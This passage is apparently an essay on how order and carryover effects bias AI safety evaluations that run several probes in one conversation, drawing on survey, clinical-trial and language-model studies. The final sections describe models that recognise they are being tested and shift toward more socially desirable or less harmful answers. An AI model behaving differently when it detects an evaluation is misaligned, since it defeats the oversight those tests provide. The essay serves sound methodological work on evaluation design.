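As with two probes, it can't separate the average carryover from the position effects. This does no harm if the evaluator reports each probe's predicted rate in first position. But analysts often define the position effects so that they sum to zero, as Koner does. A probe's rate reported this way is an average over positions and still includes carryover.

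Jiang and Ding work out what such a regression requires for experiments with two treatments and any number of periods. The orders used and the assumptions must together determine every coefficient. Their estimates remain valid even if the regression describes individual outcomes badly, as long as the assumptions hold on average. They list cumulative exposure, delayed responses and learning as reasons carryover might last longer than the analyst assumed.

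The adjustment also fails when probes differ in how strongly earlier turns affect them. In the ten-probe case where the contrast came out at −6 points, even with a Williams design and no sampling error, fitting the standard regression moves the contrast only from −6.00 to −5.96, while the true value is 30. The regression allows each probe to have its own effect on the next answer, but here the shift depends on the probe being answered.

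A more flexible regression could give every ordered pair of probes its own shift. With four probes, it would have twelve shifts and four rates, one parameter for each of the 16 averages. Each shift would then fit one of the twelve later averages exactly, and the four rates would come from the first answers alone. The later answers can help estimate the rates only if the evaluator assumes that some shifts are equal or zero.

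Correcting for carryover also reduces precision. Kabaila and Vicendese studied trials in which each patient alternates between two treatments over four periods. An estimate that unequal carryover doesn't affect had 5.5 times the variance of the usual one. With the same total number of measurements, it was more precise than the estimate from a trial giving each patient a single treatment only if the variance between patients was at least 4.5 times the remaining error variance. That ratio is far lower for conversations with one model, so fresh contexts would give a more precise estimate.

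## What human surveys and crossover trials show about carryover

The error that remains after counterbalancing depends on how unequal the carryover is. Researchers have measured carryover in people for decades, and in many cases it made the contrast smaller.

### The Clinton and Gore poll

In September 1997, Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half the respondents rated Clinton first and half rated Gore first. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, reports the four ratings, from which the averages and differences follow:

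| | First question | Second question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% | 53.5% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Gore's lead | 18 points | 3 points | 10.5 points |

Each rating moved towards the other. Clinton gained 7 points when he followed Gore, and Gore lost 8 when he followed Clinton. These shifts have opposite signs, so they add up in the difference between the ratings. Gore's counterbalanced lead is 7.5 points smaller than his lead in first answers. A shared position effect can't explain this, because it would have moved both ratings in the same direction.

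Comparing the two orders would not have exposed the error, because Gore led by 10 points among respondents who rated Clinton first and by 11 among those who rated Gore first. An analyst who saw only those two leads might reasonably have concluded that order didn't matter.

This pattern would appear if a fraction r of respondents repeated their first answer and everyone else answered the second question as if it stood alone. Kang shows that the second rating would then move towards the first by r times the difference between the two ratings. With r at 0.42, each rating moves by about 7.5 points, close to what Gallup found. The symmetry assumption fails even though people repeat themselves equally often in both orders, because repetition raises the lower rating and lowers the higher one. The counterbalanced contrast is 1 − r times the true contrast, so it is correct only if nobody repeats their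 first answer or the true contrast is zero.

Repetition is probably not the general explanation for order effects in surveys. Kang cites Wang and colleagues, who used 72 datasets to test a regularity called the quantum question equality. They rejected a version of the repetition account because the size of the order effects was almost unrelated to the difference between the ratings (a correlation of 0.04).

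### Asking the same people twice

Political scientists have recently debated whether to accept such effects in return for precision. In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) recommended that survey experimenters measure each respondent more than once whenever possible. One of their six experiments compared "welfare" with "assistance to the poor". In Liu and Zhang's reanalysis, adding the second answers barely changed the estimated wording effect of about −0.28 but cut its standard error from 0.070 to 0.033.

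Doubling the number of answers by recruiting more people would have cut the standard error only to about 0.05. The rest of the gain in precision came from using subjects as their own controls. Someone who favours public spending tends to support it under either wording, and subtracting one of their answers from the other removes that general attitude. Conversations with one model offer little of this gain.

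The small change in the estimate is weak evidence that carryover was symmetric, because the experiment was too small to rule out a large carryover gap. Liu and Zhang calculate that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap was at least 0.34 points, which is larger than the wording effect.

*Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reports a much larger test, in which 13,163 American adults each took part in six experiments. The researchers measured each respondent's opinion once in two of the experiments, chosen at random, and twice in the other four. In three of the six, measuring twice meant asking both wordings of a question in random order. The table gives the wording effects on a scale from 0 to 1, first from people who answered one wording and then from people who answered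 both. AmeriSpeak recruits its panel by random sampling, while people volunteer for Prolific and Lucid.

| Comparison | AmeriSpeak | Prolific | Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Assistance to the poor" or "welfare" | 0.202 → 0.159 | 0.165 → 0.110 | 0.169 → 0.135 |
| Affirmative action for women or for racial minorities | 0.095 → 0.079 | 0.094 → 0.053 | 0.094 → 0.079 |
| Opioid clinic two miles away or a quarter mile away | 0.113 → 0.101 | 0.071 → 0.126 | 0.047 → 0.050 |

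The effect shrank in seven of the nine comparisons. Over all 18 (six experiments in three samples), the average reduction was 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.5% to 28.5%. Three of the six experiments asked for an opinion before and after the treatment, so they had no order to counterbalance. For the wording experiments alone, the reduction was 14.9% and not statistically significant, mainly because the clinic effect grew by three quarters on Prolific. Without that result the reduction is 22.7%, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers decided to exclude it after seeing the data.

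These averages understate how much carryover changed second answers, because half the data are first answers. For the "welfare" experiment, Liu and Zhang estimate a carryover gap of −0.119, averaged over the three samples. The combined effect averages about 0.135, which implies an effect of roughly 0.19 in first answers and 0.08 in second answers.

Jordan and colleagues still recommend measuring twice in most studies, because it cut the standard error by about half. The later journal version, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, recommends it for "many practical research applications". Whether the added precision outweighs any bias depends on the sample size. In the AmeriSpeak "welfare" experiment, which had roughly 1,300 respondents, a second answer lowered the standard error from 0.018 to 0.009 but moved the estimate by 0.044. If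 that shift is all bias, asking once gives the smaller expected error in any sample of more than about 170 people, and an evaluator can usually run far more conversations than that.

Carryover is more likely to distort the size of an estimated effect than its direction. Liu and Zhang reviewed eight papers with significant effects and found that the absolute carryover gap averaged 35% of the estimated effect. Half the gap enters the estimate, so the typical error was about 18% of the effect. The gap would have had to exceed the effect for the average result to lose significance. Some of these gaps are very noisy (one paper's comparisons averaged 24 respondents), which inflates the 35%.

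Carryover sometimes shrinks effects in surveys, but McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, found evidence in two experiments that measuring the same people repeatedly made effects larger. An analyst therefore can't correct a counterbalanced contrast by adding back a standard 20%.

### Poulton's asymmetrical transfer

The British psychologist E. C. Poulton warned in the 1970s against giving the same people several experimental conditions, arguing that exposure to the other conditions often changes the effect of each one. He said researchers should use separate groups, or at least check their results against them. Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, takes an example from this debate in which subjects wait up to one second for a signal, then press a key as fast as they can. If each subject gets a random mixture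 of waits, reaction times can either rise or fall as the wait gets longer, depending on whether the mixture leads people to expect the signal more or less strongly as time passes.

A more serious case comes from stress research, where three similar experiments tested mild heat together with a second stress (low-frequency noise, the sedative hyoscine or a night without sleep). Performance in the control condition depended on which second stress the experiment included. This bias could create an apparent effect or turn a positive effect into a negative one. Transfer between two conditions could also help performance in one order and harm it in the other, and balancing the orders can't cancel either kind of shift.

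The control condition is the worrying part for an evaluator because it is an absolute level, not a difference between conditions. By analogy, a model's measured rate of helping with the lock-picking request could change because someone replaced another probe in the set. Two evaluators could then report different rates even if they used the same request, the same model and perfectly balanced orders.

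*Asymmetrical Transfer* (1983) raises the same problem in drug experiments, where the order of treatments may largely determine the result. A drug's effect can look smaller or larger than it is, and having taken the drug earlier can change how people perform on the placebo. Suggested causes include too short a washout, strategies that people learn in one condition and keep using in the next, and state-dependent learning, in which people remember material better in the state in which they learned it. The paper reanalyses a study of benzhexol and memory to illustrate the problem, which it describes as "probably much more common than is generally realized".

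Greenwald agreed that counterbalancing is only a partial remedy, partly because interference may run in only one direction. But he disputed that separate groups always give the right answer, because a person who receives a single condition still has a context, made up of that condition and everything that happened before the experiment. In his view, the better design has a context that resembles the setting the researcher wants to learn about. People usually see newspaper columns and advertisements in clusters, for example, so a study of persuasion may be more realistic if each person reads several messages from different sources. For models, this is the same argument from realism, and it doesn't extend to a series of unrelated probes.

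### When doctors use crossover trials

Medical researchers limit carryover by using crossover trials selectively. According to Shi and Ye, the design is most common for treatments whose effect disappears when the patient stops taking them. The outcome must also be reversible, so a trial that counts deaths is unsuitable. Typical uses are early studies of dosing and how the body processes a drug, and later trials in chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, pain and asthma.

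Most of these trials include a washout. In a passive washout, the patient goes without treatment for a while. In an active washout, the patient starts the next treatment immediately, but the researchers wait to measure until that treatment's effect has settled.

Some trials can't include a passive washout, a break between treatments. The MTN-034/REACH trial compared a monthly vaginal ring with a daily pill for preventing HIV in girls and young women aged 16 to 21. Participants used one and then the other, and the researchers measured safety and how consistently participants used each method. The researchers considered a break between the two unethical because it would have left people at risk without protection.

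Even a long break between treatments might not have prevented carryover. The ring requires no effort for a month, and Shi and Ye suggest that someone used to this could find a daily pill especially burdensome. They call this behavioural carryover because it comes from a change in the participant's habits, not from a drug left in the body. Moving from pills to the ring might have a different effect, since the routine becomes easier.

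Shi and Ye also explain why trial designers can sometimes tolerate carryover. If part of the treatment's effect persists into the control period, patients do better on the control than they otherwise would, and the measured difference shrinks. A test of whether the treatment is better then produces no extra false positives, though it misses more real effects. That error is cautious when a company has to prove that its drug works, but in a safety evaluation, missing a real difference could mean overlooking the version of a request that gets a model to help with something dangerous.

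### Where models differ from people

People forget their earlier answers, which may limit carryover. In the three before-and-after experiments of Jordan and colleagues, 30% of second answers differed from the first, and in half of those cases the respondent reported no change of opinion. The treatment effect shrank by 54% among respondents who correctly reported whether they had changed their answer, but by only 2% among the others. This suggests people who remember their first answer try to stay consistent with it. The researchers call the evidence only suggestive, because the treatment affected who reported correctly, and sorting people this way could produce the same pattern.

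If consistency causes carryover in models too, forgetting will not weaken it within a shared context. Even in people, putting more questions between the two measurements didn't reduce carryover. Each additional question reduced the measured effect further, by about 1.4% of the average effect, although respondents with longer gaps had also seen more of the other experiments in between.

People also tire, and they improve with practice. In Greenwald's example, subjects track a moving target under three levels of noise and get better from one day to the next. Counterbalancing spreads the practice evenly across the noise levels, but noise may affect beginners and experts differently, in which case the comparison mixes the two effects. In a chat model, any similar change is confined to a single conversation.

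Other causes of human carryover depend on the information or request in the earlier item, and these could plausibly affect a model too. Greenwald describes workers whose room gets brighter and darker during an experiment. They may notice, guess what the researcher is studying and respond to that guess, so he suggests changing the light too gradually to notice or varying irrelevant things as a distraction. Unrelated probes in one conversation can give a model similar clues. An earlier refusal can also matter. In door-in-the-face experiments, people who turn down a large request become more likely to agree to a smaller one.

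## Experiments on models that judge items in sequence

Language models' earlier answers also carry over into later ones when they judge items in sequence, as a model may do when it grades another model's output. With models, researchers can measure this effect by comparing how often a model gives an answer after each history of earlier judgments with how often it gives that answer in a fresh context.

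### The effect of earlier verdicts

Temkit tested 12 models from five providers on three kinds of yes-or-no question: whether some code is ready for production, whether a forum comment is appropriate, and whether a meal is a healthy choice. Each kind had 21 test items: seven clearly good, seven borderline and seven clearly bad. Each model judged every item ten times in a fresh context and ten times after each of several histories. Removing duplicates left 84,088 calls.

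A history consisted of 5, 10, 20 or 50 judgements of other items, which Temkit wrote into the conversation in advance. The verdicts were about 90% "no" in one version, about 90% "yes" in another, and evenly split in a third. The inserted verdicts were accurate, so a model that went wrong afterwards wasn't copying an earlier mistake.

For each combination of model, item and history, Temkit calculated how far the rate of a chosen answer moved from its fresh-context rate. The average change over 8,387 combinations was −0.054, a drop of about five percentage points. Dividing that average by the standard deviation across combinations gives an effect size of d = −0.17, which is small by the usual conventions. These figures imply a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points, so some combinations moved far more than the average.

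The majority verdict flipped in 15.3% of combinations. The rate was 29.3% for code, 10.9% for comments and 6.4% for meals. Some flips must be due to chance, because when a model approves an item half the time, the majority can easily differ between two sets of ten answers. However, repeated answers in a fresh context agreed about 97% of the time, so chance probably explains only a small share of the flips.

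Ten of the 12 models showed a statistically significant effect. GPT-4.1 Nano had the largest (d = −0.34), twice that of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Those two were their developers' strongest models in the study, and both companies have since replaced them. The overall effect is less certain than its confidence interval (−0.21 to −0.13) suggests, because Temkit's software couldn't classify 7% of the responses as "yes" or "no". Depending on what those responses meant, the overall d could be between −0.03 and −0.32.

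The most important result for counterbalancing is that answers shifted even when the earlier verdicts were evenly split. The average score was −0.113 after mostly "no" verdicts and −0.101 after an even split, so nearly all of the shift appeared without any imbalance. Evaluators vary the order of probes in the hope that the effects of different histories will cancel. In Temkit's third version, the earlier verdicts were balanced within every conversation, and the answers still moved by ten points. Judging other items seems to be the main cause, since in two small models the shift was much smaller after factual questions than after evenly split verdicts.

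### Uncertain items and longer histories

Temkit also sorted the items by how consistently each model answered them in a fresh context. The average score was −0.041 (d = −0.15) for items a model always answered the same way and −0.135 (d = −0.36) for items on which its answers were most evenly divided.

We would expect this if a history changes the log-odds by a roughly fixed amount, because rates near 0% or 100% then move least. It is a problem for the assumption that order effects are symmetric in percentage points, because the model's answer will often be more settled on one probe than on the other. If one probe shifted by 4 points and the other by 14 in the same direction, a counterbalanced contrast between them would be wrong by half the difference, or 5 points.

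Evaluators can't reliably pick out the vulnerable items by reading them. Temkit had labelled some items ambiguous, but in 79% of cases involving them, the model gave the same verdict every time in a fresh context.

The length of the history made almost no difference to the score on average. The correlation between length and score was −0.001, and the fitted slope amounts to about 0.2 points over 45 additional turns. However, Temkit tested no histories shorter than five turns, and a conversation of five probes contains only histories of one to four turns.

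At least one model also departs from the average. In a separate test on code, Temkit recorded the probability that the first word of the answer would be "Yes". For Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, this probability rose by another 4 points between 5 and 50 turns when the history was mostly "no", and by another 13 when it was mostly "yes". An evaluator who extends a long conversation because the average curve is flat could therefore increase the error in some models.

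### The direction of the shift is unclear

Temkit states that histories generally push models towards "no", but the paper's formula implies a move towards "yes". The score is the change in the rate of a target answer, which is "no" for mostly "no" and evenly split histories, and "yes" for mostly "yes" ones. A score of −0.113 after mostly "no" verdicts should therefore mean that "no" became less common.

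| History | Score | Change in "yes" by the formula | Change in "yes" by the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 points | −11.3 points |
| Evenly split | −0.101 | +10.1 points | −10.1 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points | +5.3 points |

Other results in the paper support the formula. In the first-word test, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B gave "Yes" probabilities of only 13% and 14% in a fresh context, and both kinds of one-sided history raised those probabilities. Temkit also lists five forum comments that GPT-4.1 Nano rejected ten times out of ten when it judged them alone. After ten mostly negative verdicts, it approved all five every time.

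There is also an arithmetical reason to doubt the text. Fifty evenly split turns moved these two models by 30 and 45 points on the same code items. If the models start at about 13% "yes", they can't move 30 points towards "no".

This evidence comes from two small models, and settling the direction for the other ten would require reanalyzing the raw data. The direction affects the published average of 5 points. Under the formula, all three histories raise the rate of "yes", by about 9 points on average, and the published average is too small because the target answer changes between conditions.

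The discrepancy between the text and the formula also affects how well carryover might cancel. The text implies a gap of almost 17 points between answers after mostly "yes" histories and answers after mostly "no" histories, while the formula implies a gap of 6 points. On either reading, the flip rate is the same and the first two shifts are similar in size.

### Interleaving items in one conversation

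Temkit wrote the earlier verdicts in the main experiment, but in a smaller test the models produced their own. GPT-4.1 Nano, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3.5 4B each judged all 21 items of a given kind in a single conversation, in one of two orders. The fixed order put the clearly good items first, then the borderline ones, then the clearly bad ones. The other order interleaved items that should get a "yes" with items that should get a "no".

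Under the fixed order, the rate of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the time the clearly bad items began. Temkit's main text attributes this rise to a bias that built up from the model's own answers. But the bad items came last, so a model that judged every item in a fresh context would produce much the same rise. An appendix acknowledges this confound.

Interleaving good and bad items removed the climb in the rate of "no". With that order, there is no reason for the rate to rise with position, whether or not earlier answers influence later ones. Temkit's conclusion that interleaving stopped the model from settling into a pattern therefore doesn't follow either.

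In the more informative comparison, with fresh contexts, the average score under interleaving was −0.116 (d = −0.46), a shift of almost 12 points. Under the fixed order it was −0.015, which is within chance, although shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled in that average. Interleaving, which Temkit recommends when fresh contexts are impractical, therefore produced verdicts further from the fresh-context rates on average than the fixed order did.

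Interleaving is also weaker than full counterbalancing because it doesn't put each item in each position equally often. That would matter if the problem were drift over the conversation, but Temkit found no significant drift with interleaving. Changing which item comes next doesn't remove an overall shift that is present from early on.

We also can't assume that all the items shifted by the same amount, which would have preserved the contrasts between them. The reported figures imply that the scores had a standard deviation of about 25 points across items and models. Some of this comes from sampling noise and differences between models, but a comparison between two particular items could still easily be wrong by more than the 12-point average.

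### What a single earlier answer does inside a model

Armstrong tested how an earlier verdict affects the next one, which Temkit's experiments don't show. Armstrong's yes/no experiment with 22 open-weight models changed only the model's first answer. Its 3,600 ordered pairs included both orders of every pair of questions about an entity.

In 21 of the models, switching the first answer changed the probability of "Yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points, ignoring direction. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, it changed by 71 points. In that model, the second answer always moved in the same direction as the first. In most of the others, it moved in the same direction for some pairs and in the opposite direction for the rest.

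To find the cause, Armstrong looked at the models' internal states. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called a vector. Armstrong recorded this vector just after the model's "Yes" and just after its "No". The difference between the two vectors gives a direction for each question, and these directions shared a large component.

Armstrong removed most of the effect by fixing the state's position along the shared direction at its average for ordinary text across a band of layers. This kept the position from differing between the two conversations. At most 17% of the effect remained in any model, compared with at least 75% when Armstrong used a random direction instead.

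This is strong evidence about the mechanism, but the edit is not a practical way to recover fresh-context rates, because it requires access to the model's internals and can change the model's answer to a question asked alone. Even the least damaging version, which left the first token untouched, reversed 22%, 34% and 40% of those answers in three of the 19 instruction-tuned models. An evaluator who used the edit on these three models could remove the carryover and still measure the wrong rate.

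Evidence from model internals is mixed on whether carryover is symmetric. The more similar two questions' directions were, the more strongly and positively the first answer affected the second (rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.85). Similarity is the same in both orders, so this result alone would favour symmetry.

The sign of the effect depended mainly on how the answer to the second question changed as the model's state moved along the shared direction. How strongly the first answer moved the state along that direction predicted little. If this movement strongly affects the answer to the lock-picking request but only weakly affects the answer to the question about a hidden mistake, reversing the order will change the size of the effect. Armstrong asked all the pairs in both orders but didn't compare the two orders directly.

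Training and instructions also changed the response. In the three cases where Armstrong could compare a model before and after instruction tuning, more questions moved against the first answer after tuning. In Mistral-7B, for example, the share of such questions rose from 0% to 49%.

Carryover in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 reversed direction when Armstrong changed only the system prompt. The second answer moved with the first in 12% of pairs when the prompt described the model as an adult taking an opinion survey, and in 81% when it described a helpful assistant. The attention heads (components that pass information between positions in the text) that contributed most to the effect under the survey prompt worked against it under the assistant prompt. Five other models showed no such reversal, but a developer who measured carryover under one system prompt would still have to measure it again before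 relying on the result under another.

### Comparing the two orders of a pair

Kang tested the same Qwen model and reported the shift in each order, so the carryover gap can be calculated. The test used 18 pairs of questions, many from old American surveys. For each question, Kang calculated the probability of a given answer when the question came first and when it came second. The second probability was averaged over the possible answers to the first question, weighted by how likely the model was to give each one. Unlike Armstrong's measure, Kang's includes the influence of the first question itself as well as that of its answer.

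Half of that gap is the error in the counterbalanced contrast. Calculated from Kang's figures, the errors fall into distinct groups:

| Carryover in the pair | Number of pairs | Error in the counterbalanced contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none in either order | 4 | 0 to 1.2 points |
| Substantial and similar in both orders | 3 | 0.8 to 2.5 points |
| Substantial and unequal | 11 | 20 to 45 points |

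Counterbalancing worked as intended in the second group. In one of those pairs, coming second raised the two rates by 48 and 50 points. Averaging over the orders leaves each rate about 25 points too high, but the contrast between them is wrong by less than one point. In the worst of the 11 unequal pairs, coming second lowered one question's rate by 92 points and the other's by 3, so the contrast is still wrong by almost 45 points after averaging.

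These proportions may not generalise to other models. This one has only four billion parameters, and its answers were nearly deterministic for 17 of the 18 pairs, so a small influence could reverse an answer completely. The results also depended on which option was labelled A and which B. Kang averaged over both labellings, but in two of the three symmetric pairs, almost the whole effect came from one labelling.

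As in Armstrong's study, the instructions affected the results. Kang repeated eight pairs with the model playing a survey respondent. In one pair, the total size of the two shifts rose from 1 point under the original instructions to 100. In another, it fell from 98 points to 11.

### Asking for a verdict halfway through

A model's earlier judgement can also be about the same case as its later one. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 read simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases and rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. One part of each case suggested guilt and the other suggested innocence. The researchers varied the order of the two parts, and whether the model gave a rating after the first part as well as at the end, or only at the end. Each model completed 720 trials, each in a new conversation.

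The table shows the average final rating, first without an interim rating and then with one. The human results come from an earlier experiment with Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people without legal training.

| | Incriminating part first | Exonerating part first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.54 → 4.24 | 4.77 → 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 → 4.75 | 5.02 → 5.35 |
| People | 4.54 → 4.00 | 5.38 → 5.77 |

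All three gave higher ratings when the incriminating part came last. An interim rating raised GPT-4o's final rating in both orders, by 0.70 points in one and 1.27 in the other, but raised GPT-5.2's in only one order. These figures are raw averages, and random assignment left the mix of cases slightly uneven. The difference between the orders remained statistically significant for both models after the researchers adjusted for the case.

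Averaging over the two orders of evidence, which is meant to cancel the influence of order, also nearly cancels the effect of the interim rating for people, but not for GPT-4o. With the interim rating, the average is only 0.08 points lower for people but almost a full point higher for GPT-4o. The difference between the two orders also grows, by 0.93 points for people, 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for GPT-5.2.

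The experiment doesn't show whether the models were influenced by their own interim rating or by the extra turn. Bessis and colleagues suggest testing this with an interim question unrelated to guilt.

Telling the model in the system prompt to act as a legal expert, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify its rating did not remove the effect of evidence order. The instruction to reason carefully reduced the effect somewhat in GPT-4o, while the instruction about justification increased it in GPT-5.2 and made the interim rating matter more.

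Evidence is mixed on whether newer models are less prone to order effects. GPT-5.2 was less affected than GPT-4o here and than GPT-4.1 Nano in Temkit's experiment. But *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, by Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, compared asking for a judgement while the evidence was being presented with asking only at the end, and found stronger positional biases in newer models than in their predecessors.

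## Experiments on questionnaires, and on models that recognise a test

Researchers also give language models personality questionnaires, which put many similar items in one context. Most of these measure the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The model rates how well short statements describe it, and each trait score is the average over that trait's items on a scale from 1 to 5.

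### Scores that are stable across orders but differ from fresh contexts

Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, gave a 120-item questionnaire to seven models, both with each item in a fresh context and with all the items in a single conversation. In the conversation, they tried three orders: random, grouped by trait, and rotating through the five traits. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo had stable trait scores in all three. The scores of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B depended on the order, and changed most when the items were grouped by trait.

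The two GPT models moved furthest from their fresh-context scores, yet an evaluator who compared only the three orders would trust their scores more. All three orders fill the context with similar items, so their scores can agree and still share the same error.

In another test, Sandhan and colleagues replaced every earlier answer with the middle option, which the models normally chose for only two or three of the 120 items. Gemini and Llama then chose it throughout, while the GPT models chose it for about 30 to 35 items. A model that copies its earlier answers this readily is likely to be sensitive to which items are adjacent.

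Keeping the history usually made answers more repeatable. When the researchers rearranged the answer options, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same score in all three arrangements for 45% of items in fresh contexts and 91% in the shared context. They argue that the shared context is also more realistic. To test this, they had the GPT models play 32 fictional characters and compared their answers with human ratings of the characters. With history, GPT-3.5-Turbo's agreement score rose from 67.9 to 68.7, but answering at random scored 67.4, so this is weak support.

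An earlier study of GPT-3.5-Turbo found no obvious problem with order. Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, gave it a 44-item questionnaire under 2,500 combinations of instructions, wording, language and answer format. They shuffled the items each time and presented 17 to 27 of them together. The trait scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 among people. This comparison is lenient because the human figures measure differences between people, not variation in one person's answers.

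The result is still compatible with the large shift that Sandhan and colleagues found in the same model. Huang and colleagues put at least 17 items in every prompt, so they could measure how much the scores varied between shared contexts, but not how far all of them were from the fresh-context scores.

### Single items move more than averages

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, a 2026 conference paper by Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, reports on more than two million responses from at least 25 models. In the main experiments, the researchers asked the questionnaire items one at a time in a single conversation and repeated this in 250 random orders. They set the temperature to 0 so that the models gave their most likely answer and little of the variation came from chance. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same item had a standard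 deviation above 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

Trait scores can be much steadier than this, because each one averages several items. If nine items vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. A safety evaluator who reports a separate rate for each probe doesn't get this benefit.

Shuffling the items added variation only when the earlier turns stayed in the context. To isolate the effect of this history, Tosato and colleagues used reworded questions and compared asking them within a conversation with asking each one alone. History made answers more variable in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters and less variable in the four larger ones. This may not mean the larger models are more robust. Their scores are more extreme, which leaves less room to vary, and an answer can be consistent across histories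 but still differ from the one given in a fresh context.

Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, found a similar difference between averages and single items. They had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash play 1,141 invented Koreans, each answering 36 survey questions in one prompt. They ran the questionnaire three times in a fixed order and once with a different random order for each person. The table compares some of the results with a national survey.

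| Share who use | Survey | Fixed order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short videos | 69.8% | 33.4% | 60.1% |
| Paid content subscriptions | 22.9% | 40.1% | 49.8% |
| Generative AI | 13.8% | 41.1% | 46.9% |
| Social networks | 61.4% | 49.5% | 53.2% |
| Video streaming | 89.2% | 64.1% | 62.7% |
| Average error over all eight services | | 16.8 points | 14.8 points |

Randomising the order reduced the average error by only two points and did not change the direction of any bias. But the rate for short videos rose by almost 27 points, while repeating the fixed order changed no rate by more than 2.8 points. In the fixed order, the short-video question came straight after questions about streaming and YouTube, which may have lowered its rate. That question accounts for the whole improvement, since the average error over the other seven services rose from 14.0 to 15.5 points.

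Some differences between rates also changed direction. The rate for generative AI was 8 points higher than the rate for short videos in the fixed order, but 13 points lower in random order. The rate for short videos counts only the invented people who said they used streaming. Kim and Cho didn't ask the questions in fresh contexts, so their experiment shows how much order matters, but not which order produces answers closer to those the model gives when asked each question alone.

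### A housing survey in two orders

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, used full counterbalancing. They had eight open-weight models play American homeowners and renters and rate their support, from 1 to 4, for affordable housing an eighth of a mile and two miles from home. Half of each model's 720 sessions asked about the nearer project first. They studied the difference between the two ratings, near minus far.

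For Qwen 2.5 7B, this contrast averaged +0.03 across the two orders but differed by 0.90 points between them, so it must have been about +0.48 in one order and about −0.42 in the other. The model seemed to prefer the nearer project in one order and the farther one in the other, though the average alone would suggest that distance didn't matter.

The main question was whether distance mattered more to owners than to renters. In an earlier experiment with 843 people, moving the project closer reduced support by 0.285 points more among owners than among renters. Qwen 2.5 14B came closest, with a difference of 0.242. The reported gap between the orders implies that this is an average of about 0.06 when the near project came first and about 0.43 when it came second. Order significantly changed the owner–renter difference in four of the eight models. Among people, the change was about 0.04 and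 not significant, but Cai and colleagues didn't directly test whether any model was more sensitive to order than people were.

A large gap between the orders doesn't prove that the counterbalanced average is wrong, because two equal carryover shifts produce a large gap and no error. The 1997 Gallup poll on Clinton and Gore had almost no gap but an error of 7.5 points.

Questions asked before the housing items also changed the results. When Qwen 2.5 14B first answered two blocks of other questions, its average near–far contrast shifted by 0.29 points, even though the two housing questions still appeared equally often in each order. In the same experiment, Mistral 7B gave complete, usable answers in only 171 of 720 sessions. It completed 29 sets of matching sessions under all four conditions, all from simulated Democrats, so the planned comparison between parties was impossible. An earlier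 question can thus change which conversations an evaluator can score.

### Recognising a personality survey

Carryover can also come from recognition, when a sequence of items reveals that the model is taking a test.

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, measured this by varying the number of items in each prompt. They drew the items from a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and started a new context for every batch. Given five randomly chosen items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. PaLM 2 did so 55% of the time and GPT-3.5 45%.

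The models' scores also became more socially desirable as the batches grew. These are the averages for GPT-4:

| Trait | One item per prompt | Twenty items per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

Randomising the order of the items barely changed this effect.

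The scoring of the traits affects whether the differences between them stay the same. The difference between openness and neuroticism grew from 0.44 points to 2.07 because the two scores moved in opposite directions. If we reverse the neuroticism scale so that high scores mean emotional stability, the score rises from 3.13 to 3.98, and the difference from openness changes only from 0.18 to 0.11. All five trait scores then rise by 0.74 to 0.95 points. The carryover is close to symmetric with this scoring, but every score is still far from its single-item value.

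A longer batch could change answers for reasons other than recognition, such as the model keeping later ratings consistent with earlier ones. Salecha and colleagues therefore also told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey and then asked a single item. This had about the same effect as asking five items together, which is good evidence that recognition is enough to cause the shift, though it doesn't prove that recognition caused all of the shift in longer batches.

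Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested the same tendency in nine models by telling them to make the best possible impression. Scores shifted strongly on ordinary rating scales, and much less when the models had to choose between two equally desirable statements. The paired format would be hard to use for most safety probes, because one answer is clearly more acceptable than the other.

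### Why reordering doesn't remove recognition

Suppose a model recognises a safety test once it has seen five probes, and recognition lowers its rate of harmful answers from 30% to 10%. If the probes come one at a time, the model answers the first four before it recognises the test and the rest afterwards. Counterbalancing changes which probes come in the first four positions, but in every order the model answers only four probes before it recognises the test.

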